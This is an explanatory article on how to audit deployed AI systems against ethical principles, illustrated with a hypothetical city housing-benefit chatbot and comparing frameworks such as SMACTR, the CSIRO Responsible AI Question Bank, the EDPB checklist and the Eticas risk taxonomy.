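# Ethics Audits of Deployed AI Systems: From Responsible AI Principles to Questions, Tests and Reports

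## What an ethics audit of a deployed AI system is

An ethics audit of a deployed AI system is a structured, evidence-based check of whether a system already in use, and the organisation running it, act consistently with stated ethical principles. The academic literature mostly calls this ethics-based auditing. The deployed system consists of a model, its instructions and data sources, an interface, and the staff and procedures that turn outputs into decisions. Employers use such systems to screen applicants, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, and public offices to answer residents' questions.

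A hypothetical city puts a chatbot on its housing-benefit website. A software company, the developer, built the language model that generates the replies. The city, the operator, wrote the chatbot's instructions, connected it to the benefit rules and opened it to residents. Clerks in the benefit office also read the chatbot's summaries when they process claims. The city has published principles in which it promises that its AI will be fair and transparent, and an auditor has to find out whether this chatbot, as used in this office, meets them.

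### Responsible AI principles

Responsible AI principles are general statements of what AI systems should respect, such as fairness, transparency, privacy, accountability, safety and human oversight. The engineers' association IEEE, an expert group of the European Commission, and the OECD published three of the best-known lists in 2019. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) reports that over 75 organisations have such guidelines, including governments, companies and universities. The terms vary, but the lists broadly converge on five principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability. Justice includes fairness, and explicability includes transparency and accountability.

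This agreement leaves room for different interpretations. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) points out that a technology company and its external auditors may understand explainability differently. For the housing chatbot, "transparent" could mean that residents know they are talking to a machine, that each answer cites the rule behind it, or that the city publishes error rates. Fairness is even harder to interpret because its definitions conflict. Treating similar individuals alike, giving groups equal rates of favourable outcomes, and giving qualified people in every group equal chances are different aims, and a system generally cannot achieve them all. Organisations can also exploit vague principles. Mökander and colleagues describe "ethics shopping", in which an organisation picks principles from several lists to justify what it was already doing.

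They leave the philosophical dispute open and let an auditor work from any coherent and justifiable set of principles, provided that the organisation fixes the set in advance and defends its choice in public. This makes auditing feasible, but the result is only as demanding as the principles behind it. The auditor also cannot test a principle directly, and so needs audit questions, each about one system in one setting. Each question needs an audit criterion, which is a standard, fixed before testing, for judging whether the answer is acceptable.

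### What makes a check an ethics audit

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines auditing as a systematic and independent process of obtaining evidence about an entity's actions or properties, evaluating it and communicating the result to the people concerned. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) adds that the auditor judges against specific criteria and reports to the audited organisation, the public, a regulator or a court. A city official who tries the chatbot for an afternoon and likes it has gathered some evidence, but she has no criteria to judge it against and is probably not independent of the project.

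The practice grew out of tests of online platforms. In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed "auditing algorithms", an idea similar to field experiments in which social scientists send employers matched applications that differ only in, say, the applicant's apparent race. In 2016 ProPublica journalists used the approach to investigate Facebook's advertising tools and COMPAS, a score that estimates for American judges how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Ethical principles became an explicit standard around 2020, when a group of researchers from companies and universities suggested that third parties verify developers' claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness, and Raji and colleagues published SMACTR, a staged procedure for audits inside a company. *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (Mökander and Floridi, 2021) presented such audits as a way to put principles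 into practice. In 2026 MIT Press published *Auditing AI*, a short introduction by eleven authors who write as the Marquand House Collective. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) quotes their broad definition of an audit as a rigorous check of the "core claims, expectations, or standards" that pertain to a system. Under this definition, an audit can also check the city's own promises.

An ethics audit differs from technical and legal audits in its baseline, the standard against which the auditor judges a system. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) classifies audits this way. A technical audit checks a system against a specification, such as the share of test questions a city's chatbot should answer correctly. A legal audit checks it against the law, such as data-protection rules on how the city handles residents' data. An ethics audit checks it against voluntary principles, so the auditor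 looks at what the city ought to do beyond compliance. If the city promises equal service, the auditor can ask whether residents who write in halting English get answers as usable as everyone else's, even where no statute requires it. The drug company AstraZeneca commissioned an ethics audit in 2021, in which an outside auditor compared its use of AI in drug development with its published ethics principles.

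The boundaries blur in practice because one set of transcripts can serve all three purposes, but a system can still pass a technical audit and fail an ethical one. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes an algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for additional care. It competently predicted future costs. But hospitals and insurers had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Selecting by a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. An auditor who accepted cost as the target and checked only the accuracy of the prediction would have missed the problem.

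Ethics audits also differ from impact assessments, in which an organisation estimates before launch how a system might affect people. An auditor examines what a deployed system is doing or has done. The auditor can use the earlier assessment, for example by checking whether elderly residents struggle with the chatbot as the city forecast. Certification differs from both because it ends in an official document stating that a product has reached a certain level. An audit can provide evidence for a certificate but doesn't have to lead to one.

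Audits vary widely in scope. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy organisation, describes a range from broad reviews that use a taxonomy of harms to analyses of one harm with one defined metric, and sees merits in each (CDT, 2025). A broad review suits a system whose harms nobody has yet identified. An audit with a single metric is more likely to lead to a specific correction, but it leaves everything else unexamined.

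### Who audits, and why independence matters

Four kinds of auditor could examine the housing chatbot. The city could use its internal audit office or hire a consultancy. University researchers, journalists or a tenants' association could test the public website without asking permission. A regulator could use legal powers to demand documents. Some laws already require operators to arrange audits themselves.

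An auditor is independent if they do not answer to the people whose work they are examining. Mökander and Floridi require only that the audit run independently of the organisation's day-to-day management, so an internal office that reports to the city council could qualify, but the team that built the chatbot could not. Diakopoulos would call that team's work an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Glossary of Terms* similarly reserves the word "audit" for independent evaluations.

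Independence matters because organisations tend to go easy on themselves. Internal auditors see more than outsiders do, but Mökander, Schuett and colleagues warn of collusion, and of managers who ignore recommendations that threaten their business interests. The Facebook case shows the danger of relying on a company's own account. According to Guillaud (2026), in *Auditer l'IA*, a French review of the MIT Press book, the company maintained for years after ProPublica's 2016 investigation that it had solved the problem of discriminatory advertising, while journalists and researchers who tested the system kept finding new evidence. Meta removed the feature at issue only in 2022, under a settlement with the US Department of Justice in which it also paid 115,000 dollars and accepted regular independent audits.

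Hiring an outside firm does not by itself make an audit independent. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites other industries in which companies selected, paid or employed their auditors and could use nondisclosure agreements to keep the findings private. Auditors can also be funded in other ways. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues list five institutional models: private firms paid by the audited company, government agencies, industry bodies funded by members' fees, non-profits funded by grants and donations, and international organisations. They do not recommend one over the others, and no single model would suit every sector.

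An auditor can also be too distant from the operator. An adversarial auditor, who works without the operator's cooperation, is well placed to expose harm but may never learn its cause. A collaborative auditor gets documents and interviews but comes under some pressure to reassure. Mökander cites the accounting scholar Michael Power, who held that the main function of financial auditing is to produce comfort. It therefore seems sensible to treat independence as a matter of degree and to look at who chose the auditor, who paid and who controlled publication.

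Often nobody pays for an audit. In *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing*, Magaard (2026) counts fewer than twenty published audits of deployed systems by contracted or fully outside auditors across the Global South over a decade, although hundreds of public-sector algorithms are documented there. She attributes this more to a lack of funding and of obligations to audit than to a shortage of skill.

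### The organisation, the model and the application

In their blueprint, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues describe three layers at which an auditor can examine a language-model system. At the governance layer, the auditor examines an organisation's procedures, incentives, division of responsibility and quality controls. At the model layer, the auditor tests the trained model before anyone adapts it to a particular use, looking at properties such as performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, truthfulness and the risk of leaking training data. At the application layer, the auditor checks whether the product's purpose is legal and ethical and fits the model's intended uses, and then how its outputs affect people.

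According to the blueprint, the model matters as well as the application, even though residents deal only with the application, because some faults are best corrected in the model itself. If the model handles Somali badly because its training data contained little Somali, no rewording of the city's instructions will fully fix the problem. The application also needs to be examined, because whether a difference in treatment amounts to unjust discrimination depends on the setting. A clean result for the model is therefore only weak evidence that the housing office's system treats residents fairly.

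The blueprint applies governance audits only to the companies that develop language models, because extending them to all the many organisations that build on those models would probably not be feasible. That restriction looks too narrow for an ethics audit of one deployed system. The software company cannot tell an auditor whether anyone at the city reads complaints about the chatbot or has the authority to switch it off, because those are matters of the operator's governance.

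Combining the layers is difficult in practice. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) finds that few evaluation resources address both how a system is designed and deployed and the outcomes it produces. An auditor who sees only outcomes may know that the chatbot fails tenants with irregular incomes without knowing whom to hold responsible. If the auditor sees only the process, good documentation may lead them to approve a chatbot that fails those tenants.

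### Three kinds of access

What an auditor can find also depends on their access to the system. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define the main kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and study the outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's internals, including its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and train it further as an experiment. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the internals. Outside-the-box access covers documentation, source code, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests.

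Evidence gathered by outsiders can help bring about regulation. American Airlines developed the reservation system SABRE in 1960, and competitors later noticed that their flights were missing from its search results. They compiled data on the omissions, the US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983, and the board eventually banned what it called "display bias". Danaé Metaxa, a co-author of *Auditing AI*, describes this case in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026) and notes that AI audits still typically proceed without the audited company's cooperation.

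*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper by Cen and Alur, treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited. Casper and colleagues list the weaknesses of black-box access without disputing that it is useful. An auditor cannot test every possible input, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. The auditor also cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

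The access an auditor needs depends on the audit question. Black-box testing is enough to learn whether the chatbot misstates the income limit, if the auditor reaches the same version with the same settings as residents do. To learn why, the auditor probably needs outside-the-box access to the city's instructions and the rule documents behind the chatbot. White-box access matters most for questions about the model itself, such as whether further training would remove its safeguards. A supplier that rents its model to a city may not offer white-box access at any price.

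### What deployment adds

Tests before launch rely on inputs that somebody thought of in advance. Once a system is in use, people enter misspellings, incomplete accounts and questions nobody planned for. Mökander and Floridi list 16 constraints on ethics-based auditing, including that tests may not indicate how a system behaves in real-world environments. Mökander also describes research by DeVos and colleagues in which users identified harmful behaviours that formal testing had missed.

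Staff are part of the system as well. A clerk may copy the chatbot's summary into a decision, correct it or ignore it. An error in the summary does damage if the clerk copies it and none if the clerk ignores it, so an auditor who tests only the software will not see what effect the error has.

The city may not know what data the model learned from or when the software company last replaced the model, and its contract may give it no right to ask. The company knows little about how clerks use the summaries. Diakopoulos therefore argues that an effective audit may need access to several organisations. If a supplier refuses access, the auditor will be missing evidence, and the lack of a finding there should not count as a pass.

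The main advantage of auditing a deployed system is its record of past behaviour, which includes conversation logs, complaints, benefit decisions and appeals. An auditor can use this record to examine what happened to actual claimants, whether after a specific incident, at intervals or continuously. The record is incomplete, and leaves out, for example, residents who gave up on the chatbot before typing a question.

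### Why the same system gives different answers

Unlike a paper form, which has the same questions for everyone, a chatbot accepts any sentence and writes a new reply each time. If it gives two residents different answers, that is not yet evidence of a fault. Such a difference has five possible causes, and an auditor should not treat them alike.

| Why the output differs | Example from the housing chatbot | Fault or normal working? |
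|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts differ | One resident has two children, another has none | Normal, and required; a fault if the answer fails to change, or changes wrongly |
| Irrelevant wording differs | "Can I get help with rent?" against "Am I eligible for housing support?" | A fault if the substance changes; a change of phrasing is normal |
| The system samples outputs at random | The same question, sent twice, gets two replies | Normal for phrasing; a fault if eligibility advice changes |
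| The user or interface context differs | One resident is logged in, another uses the phone app | Normal if the context bears on the claim; otherwise a fault |
| Someone has changed the system | The supplier installs a new model version | Normal as maintenance; a fault if results worsen or nobody retests |

An AI system may need to give different answers when the relevant facts differ, but the quality of its answers should not differ. Metaxa's group tested chatbots on abortion law across the 50 US states, where the correct answer depends on the state. Penn Engineering reports that accuracy averaged around 78 per cent but ranged from 99 per cent for Vermont to 44 per cent for North Dakota, and was generally lower for states with more restrictions. The auditor of the housing chatbot should expect different advice for students and pensioners, but object if the advice to students is wrong much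 more often than the advice to pensioners.

An auditor can easily confuse the effects of wording with chance. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and most products draw from those probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely word. Suppose the chatbot gives the right answer about student eligibility nine times in ten, however the resident phrases the question, and each reply is independent. An auditor who sends two phrasings once each will get one right and one wrong answer with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and may wrongly attribute the difference to the wording.

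The remedy is to send each phrasing many times. Test-retest agreement, the rate at which the same input sent twice under the same conditions gets the same graded result, is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 in this example. The auditor has reason to suspect the wording itself only if agreement between the two phrasings falls clearly below 0.82. Repetition also exposes errors that a single trial would probably miss. The auditor needs 29 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one wrong answer, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. A one-in-ten error is still a fault even when chance explains it, because a resident's rent should not depend on chance.

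Context is the most open to dispute of the five. Personalisation, meaning changes in answers based on what the system knows or infers about the user, is helpful when the chatbot uses the household size in a resident's account, but it is a fault when the chatbot gives vaguer advice because a name looks foreign. Some cases fall in between. For example, using simpler language for someone who writes simply helps if the content stays complete, but does harm if the answer leaves out a condition. The auditor has to decide which context is relevant before testing, because almost any difference in answers can be explained away afterwards.

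A supplier can replace the model overnight, and the city can edit the instructions, so results from March may not apply to the chatbot in use in June. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues conclude that one-off audits cannot give meaningful assurance for language models and that monitoring has to continue after deployment. At a minimum, the auditor should record the version tested and name an expiry condition, meaning a change, such as a new model version, that invalidates the findings until someone repeats the tests.

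## Frameworks for turning principles into audit questions

An auditor has to make several decisions to get from a published principle to a test result, and making them carelessly may mean measuring the wrong thing precisely. Four published frameworks guide auditors through these decisions. SMACTR is designed for audits inside companies. The Responsible AI Question Bank comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, commissioned a checklist for auditing AI. Eticas, a firm that sells AI audits, maintains a taxonomy of risks. The frameworks differ in how detailed they are, but each leaves the last decision, how good a result has to be, at least partly to whoever runs the audit.

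### Seven steps from principle to criterion

The housing-benefit chatbot combines a commercial language model with a collection of council documents, including the benefit rules, the income tables and the guidance for claimants. When a resident types a question, the software searches the collection for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question, and the model writes a reply. A reply can be wrong because the search found the wrong passage or because the model misread the right one. An auditor could assess whether this arrangement is fair as follows.

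1. Choose the principle. The auditor takes fairness from the city's own published list, so the city cannot easily reject the standard later.
2. Say what the principle requires in this setting. In a benefit office, fairness could mean that two residents with the same household facts get equally correct advice, however well they write.
3. Name who could be harmed and how. Some residents misspell words, write in dialect or carry over grammar from another language. A search for "they cut my hours can i get help wit rent" may miss guidance headed "Reduction in earned income". A resident who wrongly learns that she does not qualify may never claim.
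4. Write a question that someone could answer "no". "Is the city committed to fairness?" fails this test. "Do residents who write in non-standard English get correct eligibility answers as often as others?" passes it.
5. Name the evidence. The auditor writes pairs of test questions that describe the same household in standard and non-standard English, and benefit specialists grade the replies against the council's rules.
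6. Choose a measure. Here it is the difference between the two groups' shares of correct answers.
7. Fix the criterion before testing. The city and the auditor agree on a permitted gap of 3 percentage points.

The auditor should choose the limit before seeing the results. If she sees a gap of 4 points first, she will feel some pressure, from the city or from herself, to decide that 5 is tolerable. Even when chosen in advance, a limit of 3 points is still a judgement. If 10,000 residents a year ask about eligibility in non-standard English, a gap of 3 points means 300 more wrong answers than they would get at everyone else's error rate. A tenants' association might reasonably call that too many, so the auditor should record who chose the limit and why.

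The criterion must also specify how much testing is enough. Suppose the chatbot is right about 90 per cent of the time for both groups. With 500 independent questions for each group, the 95 per cent margin of error on the gap is about 3.7 points, so the true gap could exceed the limit even if the measured gap were zero. With 2,000 questions for each, the margin falls to about 1.9 points. Under a cautious rule, the chatbot would pass only if the whole range of plausible gaps lies within the limit, and fail only if the whole range lies beyond it. Any other result would be inconclusive.

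Auditors rarely go through the steps once and in order. While looking for evidence, an auditor may find, for example, that many residents dictate their questions into a phone. Spelling then matters less than she assumed and speech recognition errors matter more, so she has to go back to the third step.

### Working out what could go wrong

Naming the harm takes the most knowledge of the setting, and SMACTR covers this step extensively. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) named SMACTR after its stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact is a document that the audit needs or produces.

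Raji and colleagues describe the audit process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". During scoping, the auditors confirm which principles apply, review the intended use and assess the likely social impact, but hardly examine the system itself. During mapping, they list the people involved, interview engineers and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering in which a team lists foreseeable failures and their consequences. They then collect the documentation on the model and its training data, and may ask the product team to write whatever is missing. During testing, they try to provoke the failures on their list and rate each risk as high, mid or low according to its likelihood and severity. During reflection, they compare the results with the principles, agree on repairs with the engineers and write the report.

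In the worked example, an imaginary consultancy with five principles (transparency, justice, safety, responsibility and privacy) builds a smile detector that triggers a photo booth's camera when a customer smiles. The worst outcome seems to be a disappointed customer, and the mapping stage identifies who that would be: people who express emotion differently, including some autistic people, and people from cultures with other conventions about smiling in photographs. The documentation shows that 77.8 per cent of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under. The detector's uneven performance puts the justice principle at risk, and its use of face data puts privacy at risk. The consultancy can retrain the detector on more varied faces and leave the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on.

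The consultancy's other project is a tool that screens reports of child abuse. A false alarm can separate a family, and a missed case can lead to a child's death. Raji and colleagues treat the choice of which error to reduce first as a question of values that no metric can settle, and they accept that the audit may lead the company to cancel the project.

The procedure was written for internal teams working before launch. Much of it carries over to the housing chatbot, where the auditor can also compare the list of foreseeable failures with real complaints. This comparison is likely to be useful because designers are often wrong about how people will use a system. The city may have planned for short general questions, while residents paste in whole eviction letters. However, an outside auditor has less power than an internal one and cannot order the software company's engineers to write missing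 documentation.

Auditors can also look for harm by tracing where bias can enter. In the EDPB checklist *AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell (2023) follows a chain from the world to data, samples, variables, patterns, predictions and decisions, and then back to the world. She also distinguishes the model from the system around it and from the process in which people use its outputs. The text presents her own views rather than the board's official position.

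For the housing chatbot, the later links deserve at least as much attention as the training data, because an auditor who looked only at the model would miss two problems. The first arises between prediction and decision, where a clerk may accept a wrong summary because a computer produced it, a tendency called automation bias. The second arises between decision and world. Residents whom the chatbot wrongly discourages do not apply, so the city's records show few claims from them, and officials may conclude that they need little help.

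### Wording questions that evidence can answer

Once the auditor knows what could go wrong, she needs questions at the right level of detail. Of the four frameworks, the Question Bank has the most ready-made ones. In *Responsible AI Question Bank*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) extracted 382 questions from five existing frameworks by the United States, the European Union, Canada, Australia and Microsoft, merged those that overlapped, and added questions from the EU AI Act and an international standard for managing AI. The bank has 245 questions in 26 risk categories, organized under Australia's eight AI ethics principles.

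Each question has one of three levels. Level 1 gives executives an overview, level 2 is for managers, and level 3 is for the people who build the system. A chain of questions on explainability starts at level 1 with "Does the outcome result in something that all users can understand?" At level 2, the assessor asks whether the team designed the system to be interpretable from the start, and at level 3, whether the team looked for the simplest and most interpretable model it could use. Linking the questions is meant to stop an executive from answering "yes" without knowing what the engineers did. Lee and colleagues suggest that the answers further down a chain can together serve as a crude measure for the question above them.

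That works less well for a deployed system. The level 1 question here is about an outcome, while the questions below it are about the developers' efforts. A team can pick the simplest suitable model and still produce replies that residents do not understand. For the housing chatbot, the auditor should test the level 1 question directly by asking residents to explain a reply in their own words. If they can't, the auditor should use the lower questions to find out why.

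Lee and colleagues tested an earlier version of the bank in 2023 on eight AI projects at an Australian national research organisation. They chose three to five questions per principle for interviews of about an hour and a half, then returned some months later with more detailed ones. The questions brought up neglected risks. The leader of a drug-discovery project, for example, had not thought about who owned the chemical formulas stored in university repositories. Interviewees complained that there were too many questions and that some did not apply at their project's stage. The researchers then assigned questions to stages of development. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the researchers were testing their own tool on early-stage projects and had no comparison group to show what an ordinary interview would have uncovered.

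Most of the bank's questions are yes/no questions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this can encourage a checkbox mentality and want assessors to demand evidence for each answer. Raji and colleagues advise against yes/no questions in checklists and prefer to have engineers describe how they assess ethical risk. Their advice is consistent with the fourth step above because audit questions and interview questions serve different purposes. An audit question must allow the answer "no", or the audit can't find a fault. In an interview, the auditor will learn more by asking "How do you check the answers that people with poor English receive?" than by asking "Do you check them?"

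In the EDPB checklist, Galdon Clavell ties the questions more closely to evidence. She opens each block with an instruction to look for evidence and links it to an article of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. For basic documents, such as impact assessments and data-sharing agreements, the inspector records either where to find the document or the organisation's justification for not having one. One question that fits the chatbot particularly well is whether the organisation has set a threshold for how far results from identical or similar inputs may deviate from what it expected.

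The city could truthfully answer "yes" to that question even if its threshold were far too lax. Many of the checklist's other questions are also about whether a procedure exists, and a procedure can exist without working. The auditor therefore has to add a second question about results, such as how often the chatbot has crossed the threshold in the past six months and what the city did about it.

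### From a measurement to a judgement

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) explains more fully than the other three frameworks how to turn a number into a verdict. Galdon Clavell also wrote the EDPB checklist, so agreement between those two frameworks is not independent confirmation. The taxonomy's ten categories are fairness, privacy, transparency, reliability, governance, security, environmental damage, AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision), people's autonomy and an organisation's readiness to use AI. These are divided into 21 sub-groups and 70 narrower risks.

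The taxonomy separates risks from mechanisms, the ways a risk can occur. It treats worse outcomes for protected groups, such as ethnic minorities or disabled people, as one risk with four mechanisms. A system may disadvantage people who belong to several such groups, exclude disabled people, serve some groups less well, or distribute opportunities unequally. The chatbot's fairness question concerns the third mechanism, lower quality of service. With this distinction, the auditor can see what her test does not cover. For example, matched questions in standard and non-standard English would not show whether a blind resident can use the chatbot at all.

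The auditor moves from each mechanism to a probe, a procedure for provoking the failure, and then to a metric. Severity bands convert the metric into a score from 0 to 5, and the highest score determines a grade from A to E. Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate this with leaks of personal information, using published results from the benchmark DecodingTrust for an early version of GPT-4. The tests placed email addresses in the model's input and measured how often the model later revealed them. It revealed none of the addresses when the input contained no example of such a disclosure, 51 per cent with one example and 84 per cent with three.

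These rates correspond to severities of 1, 4 and 5, so the grade is E. The auditors add the label "systemic" because more than one check reached a severity of at least 3. The average rate, 45 per cent, would have hidden the most useful finding, that the model resisted a naive attempt but failed under slight pressure. The severity bands also depend on how the data leaks. The top severity starts at 60 per cent when the model reveals what somebody typed in, but at 30 per cent when it reveals personal data memorised in training, because the people exposed by memorised data have no way of knowing.

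The example shows that an auditor can write down the whole chain, but not that the thresholds are right. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the thresholds a first calibration, and they declare Eticas's commercial interest. The figures come from a benchmark run on an old model, not from an audit of a system in use. Because Eticas keeps most of its other thresholds private, a city that received a C for fairness would have trouble finding out why it did not get a D, and it would still have to decide whether a C is acceptable.

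The other frameworks leave this decision more open. Raji and colleagues ask "how close to parity is necessary to say the classifier is acceptable?" They suggest that ethics might adopt tolerable-risk thresholds, as safety engineering has done, but offer none. In the EDPB checklist, the auditor chooses among several fairness measures, and the choice can make the same gap look much larger or smaller. If one group gets 90 per cent correct answers and the other 87, the gap is 3 percentage points, but the second group gets 30 per cent more wrong answers.

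Lee and colleagues let users set their own threshold for partial compliance. In their example for the EU AI Act, an organisation answers 21 questions, gets one point for each "yes" and needs all 21 points for full compliance. With a threshold of 15, the city could lack any means of overriding the chatbot, fail five other requirements and still call itself partially compliant. Equal weights make the score easy to calculate, but a missing registration then lowers it as much as missing human control. It seems safer to give each important question its own criterion, so that a strong result on one cannot make up for a failure on another.

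### What the available tools tend to miss

An auditor who relies on ready-made tools will probably ask the questions for which tools exist. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou et al., 2026) examined the OECD's catalogue of such tools, which held 938 entries in July 2025. Transparency was the most common aim, followed by fairness and robustness. Far fewer tools dealt with explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability. The catalogue also included 24 trust marks, which are labels for AI systems or organisations that meet certain criteria. The trust marks focused on testing and operation much more than on design and data collection. Most were meant for data scientists, developers and business leaders.

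The researchers used the OECD's own labels and counted entries without assessing their quality. A low count of explainability tools might partly reflect how the OECD sorts tools that also promote transparency. Still, the gaps the researchers found are a useful test of the four frameworks.

The frameworks cover topics somewhat better than the catalogue as a whole does. Both the Question Bank and the Eticas taxonomy include explainability and environmental impact. The EDPB checklist follows data-protection law and has nothing on the environment, and an audit under SMACTR covers whatever principles the company has declared. But the Question Bank has only four questions on contestability, people's ability to challenge a decision, against 57 on accountability. That ability may matter more than anything else to someone wrongly refused help with the rent. The Eticas taxonomy places over-reliance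 on AI in a category that the firm still considers "emerging" and has not published, so an outside auditor would have to write her own entry for clerks who trust the summaries too much.

Timing is a more awkward problem. Papademas and colleagues argue that late checks without earlier ethical design can lead to superficial box-ticking. SMACTR and the Question Bank both start at the planning stage, but an audit of a deployed system is late by definition. Galdon Clavell concedes that an audit method starts from an existing system and does not prompt anyone to consider whether the system should exist. Her checklist nevertheless includes useful questions about whether the organisation compared AI with other options. The auditor of the chatbot can request the document in which the city compared it with alternatives such as hiring more telephone staff. If there is no such document, the auditor can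 report its absence as a finding about accountability.

The people affected by AI also have a small part in these tools. The Question Bank has levels for executives, managers and practitioners, but none for residents. SMACTR does better, since it calls for independent experts and marginalised groups in the ethical review, and the EDPB checklist includes a question on whether the organisation has collected the concerns of those affected. In an audit of the chatbot, tenants could help with the third step, because they probably know better than the software company how a wrong answer about benefits leads to rent arrears.

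### Audit questions for the housing chatbot

The table applies the translation steps to six principles. The thresholds are invented and would need a stated justification in a real audit.

| Principle | Audit question | Evidence | Measure | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Do residents who write in non-standard English get correct eligibility answers as often as others? | Matched test questions in both kinds of English, with replies graded by benefit specialists | Difference in the share of correct answers | A gap of no more than 3 percentage points |
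| Transparency | Can residents see which council rule an eligibility answer rests on? | A sample of replies and the documents they cite | Share of replies that cite the correct, current rule | At least 95 per cent |
| Privacy | Does the city remove identifying details from conversation logs within 90 days, except in open disputes? | The log database and deletion records | Number of older logs that still identify a resident outside an open dispute | None |
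| Accountability | Can the city reconstruct an answer that a resident disputes within 90 days? | A sample of complaints, with the matching logs and version records | Share of cases in which staff can recover the question, the reply, the model version and the council documents behind it | At least 98 per cent |
| Human oversight | Do clerks catch serious errors in the chatbot's summaries before they decide a claim? | An exercise with invented claims, some with errors planted in the summaries | Share of planted errors that clerks correct | At least 90 per cent |
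| Reliability | Does the chatbot give correct eligibility answers, and the same advice when a question is repeated? | Repeated test questions with known answers | Share of correct answers; test-retest agreement | At least 95 per cent on each |

The rows depend on one another. A chatbot that misinformed everybody equally would meet the fairness criterion, and only the reliability row would expose the problem. Consistent answers would not establish reliability, because a chatbot can give the same wrong answer every time. A reply can also meet the transparency criterion by citing the right rule, yet misstate that rule.

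For each row, the auditor also chooses among several possible meanings of the principle. She should list the meanings she considered and left out, so that a reader doesn't take 95 per cent correct citations as proof that the chatbot is transparent in every sense.

The test in the human-oversight row needs care. Clerks should know that such tests take place but not which summaries contain errors, and the auditor must use invented claims so that no resident loses money. Even then, the result may overstate how well clerks catch errors, because clerks who expect a test will read more attentively than usual. The auditor could check for this by comparing a sample of past decisions with the claimants' original documents.

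### When accountability and privacy conflict

The privacy and accountability rows conflict. The city needs stored conversations to investigate disputed answers, and the longer it keeps them, the more disputes it can settle. But residents tell the chatbot about debts, illnesses and violent partners, and somebody could leak or misuse any conversation the city stores. The EDPB checklist covers both concerns, with one block of questions about time limits for erasing personal data and another about log files and records of results. Lee and colleagues include trade-offs as a separate risk category, with questions that help an organisation identify the conflicting interests. Neither framework contains a rule for deciding between those interests.

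The auditor should not make the decision for the city, since she would later be judging her own choice. She should make sure that someone with authority decides, and record how. In this invented case, the record would first list the city's options: keep everything for six years, keep nothing, or keep full conversations for 90 days and afterwards only a sample without identifying details, together with a history of model and document versions. It would name the official who chose the third option and note the advice of the city's data-protection officer and a tenants' group. It would also explain that 90 days covers the 60 days residents have to challenge a benefit decision, plus some delay. When a resident complains, staff keep the conversation until the dispute ends.

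The record must also state what the city loses by deleting or anonymising conversations. A resident may learn that the chatbot misinformed her only when a demand for repayment arrives a year later. By then the city can no longer check her account against the conversation. It could reduce this loss by letting residents download their conversations, or by not holding the missing log against someone who makes a plausible complaint. Finally, the record would give a date for reviewing the choice, perhaps after a year, when the city can count the complaints that arrived too late to check.

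With such a record, the auditor can report that the city kept to its 90-day rule and argue separately that 90 days is too short.

### Can a system embed a principle?

The philosophers Emanuele Ratti and Mark Graves raise a more basic objection in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*. They ask what an auditor would point to in a system as evidence that it respects a principle. Nothing in a model's weights or code corresponds to justice. The usual alternative is to measure differences between groups, but they think this often leads people to pick a convenient fairness metric without much ethical reflection.

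One way to turn principles into audit questions is to ask what people are able to do and to be. The idea comes from the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed for judging social policies. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something. Someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, but only the first could choose to eat. Capabilities depend on conversion factors, the circumstances that affect whether a person can turn a resource into something useful. These can be personal (the ability to read), social (norms about gender) or environmental. For example, a bicycle extends what a person can do in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but does little for someone in a desert.

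Ratti and Graves turn this into two audit questions: which conversion factors must users have to benefit from the system, and how have its designers taken those factors into account? They apply the questions to the American health algorithm that used past spending to predict medical need. Spending indicates need only among people who can already get care, so the designers had in effect assumed that everyone had access. In another example, a company uses AI to choose diabetes patients for home-delivered meals. The plan may assume that every patient has a freezer and a microwave. If the company discards poorly scanned medical records because they are hard to process, it may also exclude patients from the underserved areas where such records are common.

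Their audit procedure has four steps. The developers document how they built the tool, software flags the passages that touch on conversion factors, ethicists or social scientists analyse those passages, and everyone meets to discuss design changes. Like SMACTR, it is an internal procedure for use during development. It is a proposal, presented without results from a trial.

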